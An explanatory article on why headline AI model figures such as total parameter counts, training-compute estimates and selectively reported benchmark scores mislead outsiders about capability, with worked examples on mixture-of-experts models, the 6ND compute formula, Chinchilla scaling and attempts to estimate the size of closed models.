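# How headline AI model specifications mislead outside observers about capability

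## What a model announcement reports and what outsiders infer from it

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes an announcement that gives the model's size, the amount of computation used to train it, its scores on standard tests and a few demonstrations of its work. A headline specification is any such figure or demonstration by which a model becomes publicly known. Journalists, investors, officials and researchers at rival companies often have little other information at first, so they use these specifications to estimate the model's capability, meaning what it can do with competent prompting and suitable tools.

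Model announcements differ in what they emphasize. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, begins with achievements from the company's own testing, including solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. It then covers speed and price. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave more weight to size and scores when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. On the Kimi site, it called the model "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters, and charted its results on 14 tests beside those of other models. It also described a simulated human that K3.1 Pro had trained to walk for 11.2 seconds.

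### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. Its parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The Hugging Face download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion. GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every piece of text, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share at a time, so a parameter count can mean either the total or the number in use.

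Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) converted 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word, though other ways of splitting text give somewhat different ratios. Tokens are the unit for nearly everything else in an announcement, including the amount of training text, the length of document a model can take in and the price of using it.

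Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Over billions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to work through problems, because all of these help to predict text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, the Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion.

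After pretraining, a model can continue text plausibly but is an awkward assistant, so developers train it further. They may first show it examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers or actions that succeed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a common version in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer receives a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor the answers that scored better than the rest.

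Improvements between models increasingly come from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the findings of an international group of scientists. The group's own *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also attributes significant gains to systems that use more computing power for intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Moonshot AI, for example, made K3.1 Pro by giving the earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training, and the score on one of the company's in-house coding tests rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Such training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so anyone comparing the two models by size would have seen no difference.

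### The formula for training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Companies often keep the figure to themselves, but outsiders can estimate it for pretraining with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues explained where the 6 comes from, and Brown and colleagues repeated the explanation in an appendix. Processing one token takes two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

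For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. (Brown and colleagues, who used the unrounded parameter count, give 3.14 × 10²³.) A machine that performed a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to finish.

The estimate is rough because it leaves out some of the computation. It omits attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, although Brown and colleagues put this at under a tenth of the total for the models they examined. It also omits reinforcement learning, which needs a separate count because the model has to write the answers it learns from. Researchers still use the formula. *UberWeb*, for example, applies it to more than a dozen recent models that anyone can download.

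Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, very different models can have similar training compute, and a small model can have more than a large one. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's count, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's.

People who treat size as a sign of strength have a reason to do so. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that errors in predicting text fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute grew. That result shaped how the field thought about progress. Headlines tend to omit that returns diminish when only the parameters or only the data increase. The result also concerned text prediction, which is a different task from writing working software or giving sound medical advice.

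### Benchmarks

Test scores are meant to close the gap between a model's specifications and its capability. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that a community of researchers has adopted as a common way to compare methods. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) takes essentially this definition from earlier work. One long-standing benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Newer benchmarks often use practical jobs instead of questions. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, which appears in the Kimi announcement, a model carries out realistic tasks at the command line, and strict tests check the results.

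The first benchmarks measured computer hardware to help buyers choose between machines. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a standard test of speech-to-text systems, which let researchers measure their progress often and work steadily towards a higher score. AI benchmarks have served both purposes since, but they serve researchers better than buyers. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. Academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress, but people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

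### Who reads announcements, and what they decide

Product teams read an announcement to decide whether to build on a model. In the interviews by Hardy and colleagues, teams used scores mainly to rule out low-scoring models, and a high score did not guarantee deployment. Teams that had the resources wrote internal tests closer to their own use. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because a product team can try a model before committing to it.

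Journalists must decide within hours how important a release is. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared less than an hour after the announcement and called the results "potentially industry-changing". Independent checking takes longer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that the model needs 44.1 minutes at maximum effort for a single task in the firm's index.

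Investors use the same figures to decide which company is pulling ahead. In December 2023, after Google presented its Gemini models with charts that put them above OpenAI's GPT-4, Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* argued that a favourable comparison could lift a listed company's share price. This is a plausible argument about incentives, but the newsletter offered no price data to support it.

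Officials have to judge whether a model calls for new safeguards and how their own country's developers compare with foreign ones. Researchers at rival companies look for methods worth copying and a score to beat. Both groups know more than the general public, but they can still misjudge a model because a company may change it after release without publishing new scores. Specialists may then compare their work with a version that no longer exists.

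### Size, best performance and reliability

Readers of a model announcement need different information, but they often have to rely on the same headline number. An official who worries about misuse needs to know what the model can do at its best, since a single success may be enough to cause harm. A hospital or a bank needs to know how often the model fails. An engineer who plans to run the model on the company's own machines needs to know how large it is.

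The difference in size between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro does not match their difference in performance. A model's best performance can also overstate its reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), built at Google, tests models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When the scoring required a model to succeed across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%.

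Weaker models fell much further. The researchers charted 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them scored at least 98.5% when one success in four attempts was enough, but the lowest score under the stricter rule was 18.6%. These figures probably exaggerate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. This does not affect the main finding that two models with almost the same best performance can differ enormously in reliability.

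### How a true figure misleads

An accurate headline specification can still lead a careful reader to the wrong conclusion, and this is a more common problem than outright falsehood. It happens in three main ways.

**A headline specification measures something other than capability.** A parameter count is the number of values a model stores, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train it. A benchmark score comes closer, but it measures success only at the benchmark's own tasks. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital. Experts had labelled the test data, but none of the tools met the expectations created by their measured accuracy.

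Scores shown side by side in an announcement can come from different test conditions. A model's score depends on the wording of the prompt, whether the prompt includes solved examples, and how long the model may work. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of 74 models, at its maximum effort and a cost of $26.54 per task. If another model's score came from a quick, cheap setting, the difference between the two scores would reflect budgets as well as models. Companies often cannot match the conditions themselves because, as Interconnects observed in 2023, a company without access to a rival's model cannot test it fairly and can only copy the rival's published number.

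Developers choose which results to announce. Suppose a developer tests its own model and an equally good competitor on twenty benchmarks. By chance alone, its model will come out ahead on about ten. An announcement that shows only those ten contains no false number, but it suggests that the model won on every benchmark tested. Demonstrations have the same problem, but worse, because a video of one success shows nothing about earlier attempts.

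Outsiders can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model. Selective reporting mostly makes a model look better than it is, but poor prompts, missing tools or a short time limit will make a strong model look weak, and so will a modest parameter count if readers take it for a measure of strength. Underestimation matters most when the ability is dangerous. In his July 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Lawrence Chan argues that OpenAI missed a real effect of GPT-4 on people's ability to plan biological weapons because its statistical method set the threshold for a positive finding too high.

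Chan, who works on model evaluations, notes that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, since even specialists find it hard to know how well a model performs. Chan answers the question in the essay's title with "Of course not", but then gives milder advice. Specific claims about benchmark results are, in Chan's words, "almost always correct", and the errors are in the broad conclusions drawn from them. A large gap between two models' scores is evidence that the higher-scoring one is better. Differences of less than one percent mean little, especially where all the models already do well, because differences in method and selective reporting can easily outweigh them.

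Chan's advice works well on current announcements. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot AI reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A reader who follows the advice would treat the first two as tied. K3.1 Pro's 7.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is large enough to count as evidence that K3.1 Pro is better at this kind of work, provided that all three models had comparable tools, time and numbers of attempts.

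## How to read a parameter count

A parameter count can refer to all the parameters a model stores or only to its active parameters, the ones it uses to process one token. The two counts are equal in a dense model, such as GPT-3, but the active count is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model. Headlines usually quote the total. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, to process any one token.

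A gap of this size is now normal. Sebastian Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 75 open-weight models, released up to October 2026, that use only some of their parameters for each token. The active share ranges from 2.9% to 20.8%, with a median of 5.5%. Readers can therefore infer very little about how much computation a model does per token from a single figure, such as the 10 trillion parameters that reports attribute to a ByteDance model.

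Developers also differ in what they include in the total, so models' headline totals may not be comparable. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main body, not counting another 196 billion in a separate memory component. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the usual count of 125 billion omits 55 billion, most of them in a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. LongCat-Flash-Lite has a similar table, but its published total of 68.5 billion includes about 31 billion parameters of that kind, according to *MoE Model Sparsity*, a site that charts these models.

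### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 61 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that selects a few of them.

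Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, set out the calculation for a common design:

1. The router multiplies the token's list by a grid of trained numbers, which produces one score, s, for each expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It converts the k scores into weights that add up to one. The weight of expert i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over the chosen experts.
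4. Each chosen expert processes the token. The layer multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results together.

Suppose a layer has four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The router keeps the first two and gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two are not used for this token but may be used for the next. The model repeats the selection at every mixture-of-experts layer. During training, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise a few experts can end up handling nearly all the tokens.

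Many models also have shared experts, which process every token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these handle knowledge common to all inputs. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K2 has one shared expert and 384 selectable ones, and a token uses the shared expert and eight of the others. Eight out of 384 is 2.1%, but 3.1% of K2's parameters are active for each token, because attention and the shared expert always run.

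The parts that always run also explain a confusing older name. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, sounds like a model with 56 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 47 billion in total and 13 billion active. The model has eight experts per layer and uses two, so the difference of 34 billion must be the size of the six unused experts, added up over all layers. Each expert therefore accounts for about 5.7 billion, and the parts that every token uses for nearly 2 billion. (The guide's own breakdown puts the common parts at 5 billion, which would make the active count 15.5 billion and so cannot be right.)

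### Memory and computation

The model may use any expert for any token, so the machines that run it have to hold all the experts in memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2's weights alone take up about 1,040 gigabytes, compared with 33 gigabytes for a dense model with K2's active parameter count.

Computation depends on the active count, at roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. K2 needs about 65 billion operations per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, needs about 810 billion. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure experts, notes that enlarging the pool of experts adds negligible computation but requires more memory. The total count is therefore the better guide to whether a model will fit on a company's machines.

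Serving many users at once complicates this. The chips have to read parameters from memory before they can use them, and different users' tokens need different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the expected number of experts in use in a layer:

n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ)

Here n is the number of experts, s is n divided by the number of experts each token uses, and b is the number of tokens that the chips process together. For Kimi K2, n is 384 and s is 48. One token needs 8 experts, 32 tokens need about 188, and 100 tokens need about 337. The formula assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, which may not hold for real text. Even so, a busy server will read most of the model from memory at each step, although each token uses only a small part of it.

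### Training compute: Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B

In the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, N is the active count. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1.04 trillion total parameters, 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The calculation is:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count by mistake gives 9.7 × 10²⁵, which is 32 times too high and enough to make a model appear to exceed a legal compute threshold.

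*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Applying the formula to the parameter and token counts gives the same compute figure. Llama's headline parameter count is well under half of K2's, but its training took more than twelve times as much computation. Meta wrote that it chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

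The table adds two more models from the data in *UberWeb*, which also uses the active count for sparse models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Correct estimate (FLOP) | Estimate using the total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
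| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee AI, used less training compute than Qwen3-8B, a model with one-fiftieth as many total parameters. Estimating Trinity Large's compute from its total parameters instead of its active parameters would wrongly rank it slightly above Llama 3.1 405B.

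These figures don't show which model is stronger. Kimi K2 scored 75.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Meta had reported 51.1% for Llama on GPQA, the larger set that includes the Diamond questions. The question sets and test conditions differed, but it is hard to attribute a 24-point gap to those differences alone. K2 came out a year later, with newer data and training methods.

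### How much data the model learned from

A parameter can only store something useful if training has set it well, and that takes data. The best-known demonstration used two dense models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examined how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. At the time, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. This followed advice from Kaplan and colleagues that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens.

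Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the resulting error in predicting text, L, with an equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters (N), and the third is the error added by having too little data (D). The values of A, B, α and β come from fitting the equation to the trained models. With a fixed compute budget, raising N means lowering D, so the second term shrinks as the third grows. This method and two others all give a best balance close to equal growth in N and D, so a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about three times larger.

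The researchers then tested the prediction against Gopher, DeepMind's existing model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute, about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, to train a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives slightly different figures, 5.46 × 10²³ for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which are also close to each other.) On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse in four.

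The comparison is unusually well controlled, but data was not the only difference. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm, which the researchers found improved results, and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. The researchers had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher by a wide margin at a quarter of its size. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on three of the four common-sense benchmarks for which both had scores.

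In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best use of less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, with about 3% of that amount. The estimate applied to dense models and K2 isn't dense, so the two don't conflict, but the estimate shows why a trillion parameters suggested much more training compute in 2022 than it does now.

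Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B on 39, and Qwen3-8B on 4,500. Developers go far beyond the Chinchilla ratio because it minimises only the cost of training, and a smaller model costs less to run. Meta reported that its smaller Llama models, trained for much longer than the ratio suggests, performed better than compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. A modest parameter count may therefore reflect a decision to spend more on training so that the model costs less to run.

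Token counts can also mislead, because models learn more from some text than from other text. Moonshot AI trained an early version of K2 on the same source text ten times, and it scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. When a language model rewrote the text in ten different ways and each version was used once, the score was 28.9%, with roughly the same amount of training text. Repetition may be a particular problem for sparse models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with up to a billion active parameters and found that the mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, meaning that they learned the training text at the expense of new text.

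Better data can also more than make up for having less of it. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model, unrelated to Kimi K2, with 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters. It was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet it scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. Its developers credit better data processing, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

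Ranking models by size can be a poor guide to how they rank on tests, as a recent release shows. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces another unrelated model named "K2", with 375 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. Its developers compared it with four open-weight models released around the same time, which Raschka lists at between 428 billion and 975 billion total parameters. The new model came first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools. The developers chose the tests, so its exact placing deserves some caution.

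### What extra experts add

Scaling experiments indicate that experts left inactive for a given token still improve a model's overall performance, so a trillion-parameter total is not mostly padding. Moonshot AI trained a series of small models that used eight experts per token and differed only in the size of the pool. Larger pools consistently lowered the error in predicting text. To reach the same error as a model with 48 times as many experts as it used, a model with eight times as many needed 1.69 times as much compute. A model with 32 times as many needed only 1.15 times as much, so the gains were shrinking as the pool grew.

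This result led Moonshot AI to give K2 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model with a similar design. K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 13% fewer active ones, so which model is larger depends on which count is used.

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, studied the same trade-off across more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured efficiency leverage, their term for the compute a dense model needs to reach a given error divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs. A leverage of 2 means the mixture-of-experts model needs half as much. They found that leverage rose as the share of experts in use fell and as the compute budget grew. Mid-sized experts gave the best results.

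From these trends, they predicted that a suitable sparse model would have a leverage of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP, then built one to check. Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for the company's Ling 2.0 series, has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones. The researchers trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two models ended with almost the same error, and the sparse model had a slightly higher benchmark average, 45.5 against 44.0. Scores on individual tests differed more. Ling-mini-beta led by 16 points on one programming test but trailed by 12 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

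An earlier study by Clark and others concluded in 2022 that the advantage of sparse models faded at larger sizes. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to training every model on the same amount of data, since they found that sparse models need more tokens to reach their best performance. The analysis by Tian and colleagues counts only theoretical operations, so it leaves out the delays and extra hardware that a large pool of experts can bring.

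A model with more experts does not always need more memory overall, either. In more than 280 training runs, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a mixture-of-experts model can match a dense model's error on the same training budget while using less memory. This is possible because the mixture-of-experts model can be smaller and use the budget to train on more text.

### Factual recall and reasoning

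Prediction error reflects many abilities at once, and extra experts improve some of them more than others. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) used artificial tasks to test two of these abilities separately. To test memory, they trained models on invented phone books and measured the largest phone book each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Memory capacity grew with total parameters, and a sparse model with only 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

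To test reasoning, the researchers asked models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. On this task, adding experts helped little, and performance depended on the number of active parameters. They also proved, for a simplified one-layer model, that no number of experts can solve some problems of this type if each expert is too narrow, while a somewhat wider dense model can.

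The same pattern appeared in models trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Sparse models roughly matched dense ones with the same total parameter count on general-knowledge questions, but fell short on mathematics and common-sense questions. These models were tiny by commercial standards, and the experiments did not include the extensive reinforcement learning that many modern systems receive.

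To address that second gap, Nakamura and colleagues trained models on 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256. Scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, kept improving as the number of experts grew. Scores on GSM8K, a school-level mathematics test, improved up to a point and then declined, even though the models were still getting better at predicting their training text. Neither reinforcement learning nor more computation at answering time removed the pattern.

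Their explanation is that reasoning needs enough training data for the total number of parameters, with the best results at around 20 tokens per parameter. This may reconcile their results with Ant Group's, since Ling-mini-beta had 57 tokens per total parameter and did slightly better than its dense rival on mathematics. Kimi K2 had about 15, not far below the suggested optimum, although a ratio from small experiments may not hold exactly for a model of K2's size.

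The division between recall and reasoning is also not clear-cut. In the HellaSwag test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Jelassi and colleagues count it as a test of common-sense reasoning, but Nakamura and colleagues group it with the memory tests, and it behaved like one in their experiments. A large total parameter count is a reliable sign that a model has room for many facts, but much weaker evidence of its ability in mathematics or planning.

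### The square-root rule

By a common rule of thumb, a sparse model should perform like a dense model whose parameter count is the square root of the product of the sparse model's total and active counts. For Kimi K2, the rule gives 184 billion. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a similar rule, which multiplies the number of expert parameters by the square root of the share in use, then adds the parameters that are always used. The paper justifies this with the intuition that a sparse model should have more capacity than its active count implies but less than its total implies.

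Three published comparisons provide a rough test. Tian and colleagues and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* report the dense equivalents of DeepSeekMoE and Mixtral 8x7B.

| Model | Total (billion) | Active (billion) | Square-root rule (billion) | Dense model of similar performance (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
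| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 13 | 25 | 70 |

The rule works well for DeepSeekMoE, is more than a third too low for Ling-mini-beta, and is off by almost a factor of three for Mixtral. Mixtral was compared with Llama 2 70B, which a different company trained on different data, so the Mixtral row probably reflects better training as well as the effect of the experts.

No rule of this form can be right in general, because a sparse model's dense equivalent depends on the task and the amount of training. On the phone-book test, the dense equivalent was close to the total parameter count, while on the shortest-path test it was much closer to the active count. For K2, those counts are 1.04 trillion and 33 billion. The square root gives a value midway between them in ratio, which is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known but a poor basis for ranking two models.

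### Estimating the size of a closed model

Companies that keep their models' parameters private often keep the counts private too, so outsiders try to infer the counts. One approach is to calculate how many parameters fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. Eight chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold at most 640 billion parameters at one byte per parameter, and fewer once the server has set aside working space. This gives an upper limit if the outsider knows what hardware serves the model, but usually they don't, and an operator can spread one model over many more chips.

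A model's output speed gives another clue to its size. Suppose a group of chips can read 20 terabytes per second from memory, and a model running on them writes 50 tokens per second for each user. Between one token and the next, the chips can read at most 400 gigabytes, or 400 billion parameters at one byte each. The limit doubles if the operator uses twice as many chips, and doubles again if each parameter takes up half a byte. A sparse model may also have more parameters than the chips read for each token.

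According to an analysis of sparse models by the research group Epoch AI, the active parameter count matters most when a server processes many tokens together and speed matters little, because arithmetic then determines the cost. When the server has to generate text quickly, reading from memory and moving data between chips take longer than the arithmetic, so speed is a better guide to the total parameter count. Epoch AI estimated that, for fast generation, a model using one expert in eight costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size.

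Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4, which assumed 1.8 trillion total parameters, shows how widely a model's apparent size can vary. Judged by arithmetic alone, such a model would look like a dense one with 275 billion parameters. In fast generation, it would look like a dense one with about 950 billion. An outsider who misjudged how OpenAI ran its servers could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than three, and inferring size from price adds more uncertainty because the profit margin is unknown. Epoch AI did use price and speed to argue that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were significantly smaller than GPT-4. It is easier to support a claim about which model is larger with this kind of evidence than to support a specific parameter count.

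Some guesses are accurate. The commentator Alan D. Thompson estimates parameter counts from price, the supply of training chips and comparisons with open-weight models. His July 2025 estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matched the figure disclosed that November, and he reports a match for Grok 3 as well. Two successes with one company's models are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of his accuracy on models whose sizes remain secret.

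The most ambitious recent attempt to estimate the size of closed models used factual recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the company Pine AI asked models increasingly obscure questions, fitted a curve relating accuracy to size for 89 open-weight models, and used it to infer the sizes of closed models from their accuracy. The method has a sensible basis, since experiments such as the phone-book test link recall to total parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the results circulated on Twitter, including estimates of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6.

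Li's own results for models of known size were a reason for caution. The method put DeepSeek V4-Flash at 1.5 trillion parameters, more than five times its real size of 284 billion. Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 both have about a trillion parameters, but further training raised the estimate from 682 billion for K2 to 1.4 trillion for K2.5.

After the criticism, Li recalculated with different scoring choices. One version, calibrated only on mixture-of-experts models, cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 2.6 trillion parameters. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimates ranged from 9.1 trillion to about 163 trillion, depending on the scoring and the questions. Li concluded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and that the paper should have given a range instead of a single number.

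Even with better scoring, recall would still depend on more than storage. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that leading models had stored nearly all the facts they tested but often failed to retrieve them. A model that gets better at retrieval would therefore look larger. Recall also depends on the amount of training data. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more data. Given 64 examples, it answered 64.6% of one set of TriviaQA questions correctly, while Gopher answered 57.2%. Anyone estimating size from those scores would have concluded that Chinchilla was the larger model.

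## How to read a training-compute figure

Training compute is a better first guide to a model's strength than parameter count, because it depends on both the number of parameters in use and the amount of training data. Llama 3.1 405B and Trinity Large have almost the same total parameter count, but Llama took about 29 times as much compute to train.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the case for using this figure in regulation. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable. The figure is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model.

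Training compute predicts capability less reliably when models differ in age or design. Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute, and Kimi K2 outscored Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. The figure is most useful for comparing models trained at about the same time with similar methods.

### Estimating compute from chips, time and money

The formula C ≈ 6ND needs a parameter count and a token count, and most leading companies keep both private. Outsiders can work from the hardware instead:

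C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020 with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At 40% utilisation, a common assumption, it performs 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

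Suppose a news report reveals that a company trained a model for 120 days on 30,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the calculation is:

30,000 × 990 trillion × 10.4 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 30% utilisation, the estimate is 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they put the model on opposite sides of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law on advanced AI.

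The precision of the arithmetic also makes compute estimates uncertain. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of about two. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, puts the factor at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

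Readers can also roughly estimate training compute from training cost. At $4 per H100-hour, $40 million buys 10 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. At the same price and utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $280 million. This check would have helped with an article that the business professor Ethan Mollick published in early 2025. After Anthropic contacted him, he wrote in a correction, reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

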